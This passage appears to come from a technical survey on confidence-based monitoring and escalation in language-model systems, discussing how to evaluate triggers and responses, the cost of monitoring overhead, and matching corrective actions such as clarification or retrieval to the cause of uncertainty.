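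Researchers have to vary the trigger and the response separately to judge the effect of each. Zeng and colleagues compared stopping, restarting and reflecting after the same drop in confidence, and the choice of response made a difference of ten percentage points. Self-REF's comparison with answer probabilities comes close to isolating the trigger, since both methods send doubtful questions to the same larger model. However, the small models were trained differently, so their answers may also have differed in quality. The comparison favours a better confidence score, but the system still applies one threshold to that score.

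A fair test also has to count the monitor's overhead. Chuprov and colleagues propose adding it to the loss from errors and the penalty for the chosen actions. Suppose an error adds 1 to the loss, a call to a stronger model adds 0.05, and monitoring adds 0.01 per question. Sending every question to the stronger model then adds 0.05 per question, while monitoring every question and sending on 40% adds 0.03. The monitor is worth having if its mistakes add less than 0.02 to the average loss.

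The defenders' reply is weaker when the system has several responses to choose from, because a single score shows how doubtful an answer is but not why. Suppose a system flags 100 wrong answers, 50 to ambiguous questions and 50 to questions about facts the model doesn't know. Asking for clarification fixes 40 of the first group and none of the second, while retrieval fixes 5 of the first and 30 of the second. Using the same action every time therefore fixes at most 40 answers, but matching the action to the cause fixes 70. The system could use a second fixed threshold to choose the action, provided that someone has built a score that separates ambiguity from missing knowledge.
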